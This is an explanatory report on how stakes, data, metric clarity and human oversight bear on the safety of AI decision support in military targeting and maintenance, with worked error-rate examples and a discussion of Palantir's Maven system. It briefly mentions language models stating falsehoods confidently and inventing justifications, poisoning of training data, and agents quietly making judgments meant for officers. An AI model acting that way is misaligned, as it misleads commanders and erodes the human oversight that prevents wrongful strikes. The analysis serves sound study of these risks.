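# How stakes, metric clarity, data availability and oversight shape the safety of AI in military decisions

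## Military decision support: the basic ideas

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise people on decisions such as when to change an engine part and whom to strike. Software for either purpose is a decision support system, which gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person who formally makes the decision. Both systems may use much the same technique, in which a program finds patterns in past examples that go with particular outcomes. But acting on a warning about a turbine blade carries very different risks from acting on a name on a target list, and four features of the decisions explain most of the difference.

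One factor is the stakes, meaning the size and reversibility of the harm that follows from a wrong decision, including a wrong decision not to act. A false warning about the engine wastes some hours of a crew's time and a usable part. A missed warning can be far worse because the engine may fail in flight, but a cautious squadron can accept more false warnings and inspect whenever it is in doubt. The targeting officer has no similarly safe option, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong person, and holding fire against the right one may lead to other deaths.

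Metric clarity is how well people can define success at a task in advance and measure it without dispute. Mechanics will agree on whether a part failed within a hundred flying hours, but officers may disagree on whether a man who drives food to a militia is a fighter. Whether a strike was good also depends on who was standing nearby and what the attack achieved, so correct identification is not enough.

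Developers need ground truth, or independent confirmation of the facts, to train a system, and users need it to check the output. The mechanic can get it by taking the engine apart, but after a strike the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory, and the official record may repeat the classification that led to the attack. Combat data are also scarce, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, and deception and unevenly placed sensors skew what there is.

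Finally, oversight is people's ability to catch a mistake before it does harm. A mechanic can usually inspect the part before replacing it, but an officer under fire may have only minutes to decide and nothing to check the software's output against except more data from the same sensors.

The rarer the thing a system looks for, the larger the share of its flags that are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. A wrong flag, such as a civilian flagged as a fighter, is called a false positive, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. In an invented example, software catches 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 engine parts, of which 2,000 are badly worn, it flags 1,800 worn parts and 80 sound ones, a precision of about 96 per cent. Among 10,000 residents of a town, of whom 100 are fighters, it flags 90 fighters and 99 civilians,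 a precision of about 48 per cent.

Even when a system's precision is high, people must still decide what to do, which requires judging which outcomes matter and how much. Prediction fills in missing information, for example by estimating an 80 per cent probability that a man is a fighter. People must then judge whether 80 per cent is enough to bomb a house in which his family is asleep, and they cannot settle that by collecting more data.

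### What the software does

Computers provided this kind of help long before the current wave of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a traditional program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program returns the same answer every time it is given the same input. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with patterns that a program extracts from large sets of examples. This allowed software to process drone video and intercepted speech, for which hand-written rules had been of little use, but people often cannot trace how the software produced a given output.

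*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a range of mostly American products and proposals and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, planning and prediction. Situational awareness means knowing what is going on, and software can help by picking out an unusual ship movement. Planning includes working out how to resupply a theatre of war, or generating a course of action, which is a candidate plan offered to a commander. Predictive maintenance, as in the engine case, is a prediction task. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) instead sorts by what the software gives the user, which can be relevant information, a prediction of what may happen or a recommended action. One system may provide all three.

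Neither scheme reliably shows how dangerous an application is. The list by Probasco and colleagues puts predictive maintenance under the same heading as forecasts of combat outcomes, and resupply under the same heading as the choice of artillery targets. Wear on a bearing follows physical laws, but an enemy commander has reason to be unpredictable. People have observed the weather for a very long time and understand its laws reasonably well, yet they can reliably predict it only a week or so ahead. Probasco and colleagues therefore want extra scrutiny for any forecast that does not rest on both well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. A calculation of where a ballistic missile will land rests on both. More data will not remove some of the uncertainty, just as tossing a fair coin a thousand times gives a good estimate of the odds but does not help predict the next toss.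 Commanders receive tactical and operational models based on things other than physics, even though research cited in the same paper found that few such models have ever been adequately validated.

A system that works well in one place can also fail in another because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions under which developers built the system and those in which people use it. Probasco and colleagues note that a model that recognises flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston would not necessarily perform well over Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. Operating conditions for engines shift in this way when a squadron moves from a temperate base to a desert. In targeting, the opponent has a reason to cause such shifts by changing how their vehicles look or move.

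Autonomous weapons are, at least in theory, distinct from decision support systems. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

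Much then depends on that person. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that is accurate enough to use. Military writers call a person "in the loop" if they must start or approve each action, and "on the loop" if they monitor the system and can intervene. A single setting can change this role, as in the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently of the operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that human's involvement. They also distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps.

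### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a military sets objectives, finds, checks and approves targets, attacks them, and assesses the results. Armies differ in how they divide this cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases, which overlap and loop back in practice.

Commanders begin by setting the goal, such as cutting off the supply of shells to an enemy offensive. Software plays little part in this yet. Wargaming programs may influence how leaders think about their aims, but Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful AI support at this level as largely an aspiration.

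The staff then look for targets that serve the goal, list them and choose how to attack them. They use software heavily at this stage. An image-recognition program may flag a warehouse with unusual lorry traffic. Other programs rank the possible targets, estimate the damage to the surroundings or propose a munition. If the target is a person, software may compare his daily movements and contacts with those of known suspects. An analyst has to decide whether the warehouse really is a depot, and someone with the authority to do so approves it as a target.

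During the mission, software can update the target's position and show which aircraft or guns are available. A commander authorises the attack. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase.

After the strike, programs can help compare new images of the depot with earlier ones, and a person judges whether it is out of action or needs a second attack. This assessment is also the main opportunity to collect ground truth, though a photograph of a burnt-out roof can confirm only that the weapon hit the building, not what was inside.

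Much of what shapes a decision to attack happens early in this sequence, well before the formal decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. When a program ranks several hundred sites, it largely settles which of them an officer will look at. The officer can reject a bad nomination, but has no occasion to question the ranking of a site that never appeared on the screen. A person can therefore approve every strike and still have little influence on which strikes are proposed.

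### What the Maven Smart System consists of

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines most of these functions in one product. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software label what appeared in drone footage. By 2019 it held more than 4 million hours of such footage from the Middle East. According to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told military leaders in a March 2026 letter that Maven would become a program of record, a status that brings long-term funding. US forces have used the platform in strikes on Iran.

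The bottom layer consists of sensor feeds: satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Palantir says these come from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Image-recognition algorithms, which developers trained on millions of labelled pictures, analyse the feeds. The software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around places that forces must not strike. Both are predictions, so distribution shift can make them less accurate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an American army corps developed the system through exercises, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and went to the developers, who improved it. That repair depended on soldiers who could tell that the output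 was poor and on engineers they could reach.

Data fusion combines the separate feeds, so that a commander sees friendly forces and targets on a single map instead of switching between programs. The information shown depends on the user's role and security clearance. Workflow software sends a proposed target from the analyst to the officer who decides, then to the unit that fires, and then back to analysts who examine the damage, and it stores their assessments. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to which target. Much of this is closer to office software than to AI. Probasco describes the older firing process as manual and full of inefficiencies, so when Maven makes targeting faster, some of the gain comes from replacing that manual work and would be there even if the image recognition were mediocre. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

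Large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of writing to produce text in reply to a request, are a recent addition to military decision support. Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* cites unnamed former officials and contractors who told the BBC that analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven to such models to identify targets and write summaries for the chain of command. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, citing Defense News, reports that American officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. No one can read that much text to check a summary. CSET warns that language models can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it, which makes users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

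The models also change. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven in early 2026, when the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on its use. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, but Claude remained in use for months afterwards, according to the BBC's sources, cited by Ubirata Online. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly published ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had already replaced it (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). He also said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but he was speaking about his own company's product. An error rate measured with one model does not carry over to the next, so each replacement needs new tests.

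The platform is also spreading to tasks at the engine-part end of the scale. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among the new uses named by the Pentagon's AI chief. An officer may soon check spare parts and review targets in the same interface. A good record with spare parts would be no reason to trust the yellow boxes in target review, but officers may forget this when both tasks appear on the same familiar screen. For this reason, Wood and colleagues argue that critics and regulators should examine particular systems and their uses instead of discussing "military AI" as one thing.

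### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such advice is safe, and each has limits. A performance test measures how often a system is right under stated conditions, but not how it performs under other conditions or what people do with its output. Researchers can study how people use the advice by varying it at random and measuring how their decisions change, though participants in these experiments know that nobody will die. Researchers can also run simulated crises hundreds of times, with language models playing governments or advising them, to learn a model's tendencies, but a real cabinet would hear from many other advisers. Accident investigators can often reconstruct a real disaster minute by minute from logs and testimony. Because they study the cases that went wrong, they cannot tell how often the same equipment and crew got it right.

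Reports from the field are the main public source on AI in current wars, and they come largely from soldiers, officials, companies and leakers who have their own interests. Official auditors have better access to documents, but they usually establish whether an organisation has procedures and follows them, not whether its decisions were correct.

Secrecy limits the public evidence on these systems. Probasco, who interviewed Maven's users and watched them at work, left out details of the system and its application because it is in operational use. Wood and colleagues concede that parts of their survey rest on "educated guesswork", and they complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not independently verify the accounts they collected, and could not establish whether GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that shares enemy positions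 with artillery units, contained any AI. Records of what the software flagged, what the officer did and what was actually there would settle most disputes, but where such records exist, the armed forces hold them.

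## Theories of when machine advice is safe

Outsiders who cannot see those records can still use the kind of decision to judge how far anyone should trust software with it. Two published frameworks can help. One borrows from economics and sorts military tasks by how much data is available and how hard it is to define a good outcome. The other is a set of questions for commanders considering a particular system. Neither treats how serious a mistake would be as a separate factor, and simple arithmetic shows how much that omission matters.

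### Prediction, data and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), marketing professor Avi Goldfarb and international security scholar Jon Lindsay apply the economic idea of complements to armies. Bread and butter are complements because when bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction much easier, so whatever people need alongside prediction becomes more valuable.

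They divide a decision into four parts: gathering data, predicting what the data leave out, judging which outcomes are worth having, and acting. Officers know much the same sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the pair's summary for general readers in The National Interest, gives the example of a rain forecast. Someone must still judge whether avoiding the risk of getting wet is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

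Someone has to decide how to act on each prediction, so an army that uses more predictions needs more judgment unless those decisions can be made in advance. In medicine, some diagnoses point to one clear treatment, so a developer can write it into the software, and one judgment then covers thousands of patients. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to consider each prediction separately. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to centralise decisions where they can fix the rules beforehand. Elsewhere, they expect that junior soldiers will have to work out whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it helps the mission.

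The pair find a precedent in earlier automation. Industrial machines took over much of the moving and shooting, and digital networks later took over much of the work of gathering and sending data. Guided weapons let smaller forces do what once took massed fire, but those forces needed more elaborate command. This history makes the argument plausible, though it does not prove that automated prediction will have the same effect.

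The argument would apply to any employer, but both complements are scarce in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn in *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022) that armies may lack the good data and clear judgment on which commercial AI depends. Lindsay points out in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) that companies trade within a system of currencies, contracts and courts, but no such system governs two armies trying to deceive and destroy each other.

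The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by these two complements:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the edge, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming works best, as in intelligence and planning | People have the edge, as in strategy and command |

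Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracies have already given it standard forms and agreed goals. Targeting error arises when a machine is given a precise goal but patchy data, so an autonomous weapon may fire on civilians or its own side. Intelligence staff, by contrast, have more reports than they can read, but they must notice when the mission or the surroundings have changed so much that the reports no longer apply. Strategy has both poor data and disputed goals, and Lindsay describes its hardest part as deciding what is worth killing and dying for.

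Goldfarb and Lindsay derived these four verdicts from theory and illustrated them with examples, but did not measure performance in any of the cells. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, is more pessimistic about the bottom row, arguing that AI cannot reliably help people understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them.

An opponent can also change which cell a task belongs in. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to attack both the data and the judgment that an AI-equipped army depends on. Adversaries can undermine the data by poisoning the examples from which software learns, spreading disinformation or adopting tactics that the training examples do not include. They can make judgment harder by presenting targets that are morally harder to strike, or by trying to split an alliance and turn its public against the war. Goldfarb and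 Lindsay therefore doubt the common forecast that AI will make wars faster and more decisive, and think that it may prolong them. This is also a prediction, and the evidence for it is indirect. Lindsay cites research finding that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. That fits the idea that people who cannot fight a machine will fight in other ways, but the drones were piloted remotely, whatever software they carried.

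The table's largest gap for judging whether advice is safe is that it has no separate row or column for stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake does. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that life-and-death choices make judgment harder, but the table counts both an order for printer paper and a delivery of blood to a field hospital as logistics. Targeting is also difficult to place. The table puts it under defined judgment because a weapon can be given a precise instruction, but officers who disagree about whether a militia's food driver is a fighter face a difficult judgment as well as sparse data.

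"Plentiful data" can also mislead. Project Maven had millions of hours of drone footage, but footage does not come with confirmation of who the people in it were. The cell for human-machine teaming also assumes that people have the time and knowledge to audit the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that this takes a lot of effort, but their framework would still put a planning staff with a week in the same cell as one with ten minutes.

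### Scope, data and interaction

Probasco and colleagues wrote their test for a commander who has been offered a particular product and may not know how it works. The test has three questions, about the system's scope, its data and its interaction with people.

The question about scope is whether users know what the system is and isn't for. A program that works out which ground an observer can see from a given point has a narrow scope, so developers can test it thoroughly. Some demonstrations instead present a language model as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about a country, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Soldiers who can talk to such a product as if to a colleague will probably ask it to do things that nobody has tested. Distribution shift can also take a system outside its scope. When the Covid pandemic changed people's habits in 2020,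 for example, models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail.

The safety of machine advice depends partly on whether the training examples support its conclusions. Forecasts of popular uprisings draw on vast amounts of social media, but there are at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This can work for missiles and ships, because engineers understand their mechanics and can check a simulation against a real test. It may not work for political behaviour, where they lack both that understanding and a real test.

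Interaction concerns what the person and the machine can do together, as a single system, and this depends partly on how the machine's advice is worded. A screen can display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it can report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second wording encourages a commander to ask how many cases there were and how closely they resemble this one. The organisation matters too, because when software appears to save time, leaders may cut staff and expect more decisions from those who remain.

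A system could do well on all three questions and still be unsuitable for a particular decision. The program that calculates lines of sight has a clear scope and good terrain data, and a trained user will understand its map. Those answers are the same whether an engineer uses it to place a radio relay or a medic uses it to find a route that snipers cannot see. An error would give the engineer a weak signal, but the same error may kill the medic's patient.

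Probasco and colleagues address risk only in their recommendations. They want commanders to set criteria for use that depend on context and risk, and to be ready to withdraw a system when conditions change. In the longer version of the work, CSET recommends examinations for operators who take part in lethal operations, regular certification of units and a designated officer who records incidents. These are sensible ways to manage risk, but none includes a pass mark. Probasco and colleagues also mention a rule made famous by General Colin Powell, that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information because waiting for more could mean acting too late. The rule does not adjust this range for the stakes, so it is the same for a supply run and an air strike.

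### How sure is sure enough

The missing pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The figures in this example are invented, since only tests can supply real error rates. Software searches 10,000 cases, of which 200 are true targets. It catches 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. That gives 180 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 27 per cent. If 2,000 of the cases were true targets, the same software would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, a precision of 82 per cent.

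To decide whether to act on a flag, let *p* be the probability that it is correct. Acting does harm if the flag is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Ignoring the flag does harm if it is correct, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* times the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when ignoring the flag would cost more, that is, when

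*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive.

Rearranging this gives the rule

act only if *p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out a general form of this rule for computer scientists. He notes that costs need not be monetary and that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

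If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, an officer should strike only when the probability that the target is genuine is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. This means holding fire on some targets that are probably genuine. If a missed engine fault is 20 times as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold for opening up the engine is a 1/21, or about 5 per cent, probability of a fault, so a mechanic should act on some warnings that are probably false.

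Software of this quality helps greatly with the engines. Suppose 200 of 10,000 engines are faulty, and a needless inspection counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed fault as a loss of 20. A squadron that inspects nothing loses 4,000 units, and one that inspects every engine loses 9,800. One that inspects only the flagged engines makes 490 needless inspections and misses 20 faults, for a total loss of 890 units.

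The same error rates are disastrous for strikes, where a missed target counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong strike as 20. Reviewers can reduce the harm, so the table includes a careful team that removes 80 per cent of the false flags and a hurried one that removes 20 per cent. Both teams also wrongly reject 10 per cent of the true flags.

| Policy | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Precision | Total cost | Review time |
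|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 200 | none |
| Strike every flag | 180 | 490 | 27% | 9,820 | none |
| Careful review, 30 minutes per flag | 162 | 98 | 62% | 1,998 | 335 hours |
| Hurried review, 20 seconds per flag | 162 | 392 | 29% | 7,878 | under 4 hours |

Even the careful team does ten times as much harm as doing nothing. To reach 95 per cent precision, reviewers would have to remove 482 of the 490 false flags. A second careful team that caught the same share of the remaining errors would raise precision to 88 per cent, but only if the two teams made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are looking at the same blurred video. One careful review is just enough where targets are common. With 2,000 true targets, it leaves 1,620 correct strikes and 80 wrong ones, a precision slightly above 95 per cent.

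The hurried review barely improves on no review, even though a person approves every strike. Its twenty seconds per flag is about what Israeli officers reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza. The link between time and quality in the table is an assumption, and learning how people treat a machine's suggestions requires experiments such as the one with West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). At half an hour per flag, 670 flags would occupy one person for more than eight working weeks, so a headquarters that wants careful review must either hire many reviewers or accept fewer flags.

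A fair comparison would also include the strikes officers would order without the software, since officers make mistakes too. If they would order more wrong strikes than the software for the same number of correct ones, the software could be an improvement even if it fell short of the threshold.

Nobody can prove that a wrong strike is exactly 20 times as bad as a missed target. The threshold is 91 per cent if it is 10 times as bad and 99 per cent if it is 100 times as bad. Medical researchers have a similar problem with needless treatment. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes their solution, decision curve analysis, which calculates a model's benefit over a range of thresholds rather than at just one. A doctor who treats patients from a 10 per cent risk upwards in effect counts the harm of a needless treatment as a ninth of the benefit of a needed one. *A Consequentialist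 Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging only over the thresholds relevant to the decision, since a model that is useless at those thresholds may still do well at others.

Under this method, the benefit in the careful review is 162 correct strikes minus 98 wrong ones, with each wrong strike weighted by its harm relative to a miss. It is positive only if a wrong strike is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a miss. Officers who disagree about whether a wrong strike is 10 or 100 times as bad can still agree that these flags are not good enough.

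### What the percentages leave out

Precision is an average over all flags, but an officer has to decide about a single flag. If the software attached a trustworthy probability to each flag, the officer could act on the few above 95 per cent and ignore the rest. The scores must be calibrated for this to work, meaning that about 95 of every 100 cases with a score of 95 per cent turn out to be true. Many programs produce scores that only rank cases, and *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the threshold rule does not work with those scores.

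Even well-calibrated scores become too high when targets become rarer. Developers often train software on equal numbers of targets and other objects, because it would otherwise see too few targets. Elkan proved how to correct a probability when the share of targets changes. If a program trained on an even mixture gives a vehicle a 95 per cent chance of being a missile launcher, but only 2 per cent of the vehicles in the area are launchers, the correct figure is about 28 per cent. The correction assumes that launchers and lorries still look as they did in training, so it fails if an enemy disguises launchers as lorries.

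The simple rule also assumes that a correct strike does no harm. If bystander deaths cancelled half the benefit of a correct strike, the threshold in the example would rise from 95 to almost 98 per cent.

The law of war prohibits some harms outright, whereas the formula lets a large enough gain justify any harm. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, forbids attackers to make civilians the object of attack, whatever the military gain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that tests language models against the treaty's targeting rules, adds that an attack without a specific military objective is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. The rule of proportionality applies only once the target is lawful, and it requires the commander to compare the likely harm to nearby civilians with the military advantage. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence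 in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says commanders should make this comparison in light of the situation at the time, which a developer cannot know beforehand.

The treaty also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, but it does not express doubt as a percentage. A flag below the calculated threshold gives an officer a good reason to hold fire, but a flag above it does not make a strike lawful.

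### Errors that nobody checks

The worked example assumed that somebody knows which flags were right. In practice people learn this for only some flags, and their own decisions determine which ones. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court wants software to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have returned.

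According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), software that learns from such records estimates how likely an outcome is among the cases that people had already picked out, whereas its users want an estimate for all cases. If an army trains a program on the vehicles it has struck and examined, the program will be able to tell launchers from lorries among vehicles that officers already thought suspicious, but it may do badly on ordinary traffic.

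Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out these problems in a single framework, notes that people observe only the outcome of the decision they make. If a mechanic replaces a part because of a warning, that part will never fail in flight, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm unless someone dismantles the old part.

The 260 strikes that followed the careful review show how errors can go unrecorded. Of these, 162 were correct and 98 wrong. Suppose that analysts can confirm half of the correct strikes, because burning ammunition is easy to see from the air, but only about a tenth of the wrong ones, because few people report from enemy territory. Their file then contains 81 correct strikes and 10 wrong ones, which gives a precision of 89 per cent when the true figure is 62. The file also omits all the missed targets, 20 that the software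 overlooked and 18 that the reviewers rejected, because nobody went back to look at either group.

More of the same data would not correct the error. The other 169 strikes might all have been right or all wrong, so the true precision could be anywhere between 31 and 96 per cent. Statisticians call this partial identification, which means that the data limit the answer to a range but cannot narrow it further. This range includes the 95 per cent threshold, so the file cannot show whether the system is good enough.

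*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which a single figure can still be calculated. Among cases that look alike in the records, the choice of which ones to check must not depend on the answer, and every type of case must have some chance of being checked. The strike file meets neither condition. Analysts could come closer by drawing cases at random, including rejected and unflagged ones, and watching them long enough to find out what they were. This takes drone hours that commanders would rather use on the next target. Checking engines is much easier, because a squadron can open up a few chosen at random from those the software has passed as sound.

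*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* offers a partial substitute for confirmed answers. Where experts nearly always make the same choice, developers can treat that choice as correct. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right. But officers who share a mistaken belief about what a fighter looks like will also agree, and software trained on their choices will repeat the mistake.

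### When the measure replaces the aim

Armies that cannot measure what they want often measure something close to it, which *Ground(less) Truth* calls a proxy. Courts use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, although the police do not catch everyone who reoffends. A bombing campaign may aim to stop an offensive, but its success takes months to judge, and people will dispute it even then. An army may instead use the number of targets a headquarters has processed as a proxy, because that figure is available every evening.

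The hurried team in the worked example scores better on that measure. It handles 180 flags an hour against the careful team's two, and approves 554 strikes against 260. Both teams hit the same 162 genuine targets, so the 294 extra strikes that make the hurried team look more productive are all mistakes. An officer can report these numbers without being dishonest or careless. If promotion and staffing depend on them, a team that spends half an hour on each flag will have to explain why it is so slow.

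Software makes this more likely because it makes counting easy. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that armed forces increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital representation of the enemy. In a database, a destroyed depot is a closed entry whether it held half of an army's shells or only tents, and even if the enemy had moved the shells the day before. A list of closed entries also does not show whether the enemy is closer to giving up.

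Maintenance has proxies too, such as the number of aircraft ready to fly. A commander could improve that figure by postponing inspections, but engines would then fail, and the squadron would find out within months that the figure had become misleading. A false count of enemy losses can go uncorrected for much longer.

### More capable models

Goldfarb and Lindsay published their table in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made large language models widely known. They wrote that machine learning needs plenty of relevant data for each task and goals that people have specified. General-purpose models seem to need less task-specific data and less precisely specified goals. If they can work with fragmentary reports and infer a commander's intent from an ordinary sentence, the table may describe the limits of an older technology.

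Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, takes this objection seriously. She writes about agents, which are language models that can plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. In one of her examples, a commander says that a hostage is probably in one of several trucks and asks the system to find out which. Earlier software could have done this only if someone had programmed the goal in advance. An agent could search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes, send another sensor to look again and report a probability with its reasons. In another example, an agent compares a drone's count of vehicles with a patrol's mention of a "small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel, and treats the mismatch as a clue. Both cases are imagined, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice. But the Pentagon's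 AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks.

Davidovic thinks these abilities make human judgment less effective where it is most needed. An agent that chooses which sensor to consult, which report to believe and when it has enough evidence has already made many of the judgments the officer was supposed to make. The officer sees a clear picture and a recommendation, but not the doubtful choices behind them. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations under present or foreseeable conditions, though she thinks a ban is unrealistic. If she is right, capable models change the table because they can take on difficult judgments, but they also weaken the human check that the teaming cell depends on.

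A model that makes judgments must also weigh outcomes against each other, and it may weigh them differently from the government it advises. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested which considerations drive a language model's advice on military intervention. The chance of victory and domestic support mattered most, while economic costs and humanitarian harm had a smaller effect. A government might share these priorities, but no minister chose them, and another model could have different ones. The test used invented scenarios, and its results are weak evidence of how later models would answer.

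Some philosophers argue that AI cannot make certain judgments. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of the "naked soldier", an enemy whom a soldier catches bathing or otherwise defenceless. Software may correctly identify him as a lawful target but miss everything that would make a person hesitate to shoot. This claim about what machines can do may not hold for long, because a language model can already list reasons for sparing such a man when asked. The paper also argues that people can judge the system itself and learn from experience when to distrust it, an argument that does not depend on machines staying weak. Technical explanations of the system's output help but cannot replace that experience.

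*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes three tests that would apply to strong and weak models alike: whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, and whether decisions improve through feedback. A system that nobody can check would struggle with the third test, however capable it was. Lindsay's point about what is worth killing and dying for doesn't depend on capability either. A model might give a wise answer, but citizens cannot vote it out or put it on trial if the answer is wrong.

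Better software could still, in principle, reach the 95 per cent threshold without any reviewers. In the worked example with 200 targets, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 9 of the 9,800 other cases, where the current software flags 490. The army would then have to show that the new software was this accurate. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it would need to test the software on about 3,300 confirmed non-targets without a single false flag to be reasonably sure. Collecting that many pictures of harmless lorries is easy on a training ground at home, but in the war each one would need independent confirmation, and the collection would begin to go out of date as soon as the enemy started to drive similar lorries.

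## Performance in tests and exercises

Organisers of an exercise on a training ground can score software against a known answer because they placed the launchers themselves. The US military has published results for image recognition, target processing and plan writing, and researchers have recently added written exams for language models. As tasks get closer to what a commander does, right answers become harder to define and the published scores become less informative.

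### A missile seen from above

One US Air Force test is a simple case of distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in 2021, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, yet its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

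Such a program learns whatever features separated missiles from other objects in its training pictures. In pictures taken from the side, these might include the outline of the nose and the shadow under the launcher. Both can disappear from above, where a missile may look much like a length of pipe. The program can still report high confidence because its score reflects how well a picture matches the patterns it learned, whether or not those patterns still apply. Simpson blamed the training data, but the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the errors. Testers could find out by showing the program both one missile and several missiles from each angle.

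The false confidence matters more than the low accuracy because it changes what an officer would do. If the 25 per cent was the share of flags that were correct, the threshold rule justifies a strike only when a wrong strike is less than a third as bad as a missed target. An officer who applied the same rule but believed the 90 per cent figure would strike unless a wrong strike was more than nine times as bad as a missed target.

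Developers of driverless cars deal with this problem by collecting more images, but Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians and streetlights. Synthetic images can fill some of the gap, though they may lack the features that make real objects look different in the field.

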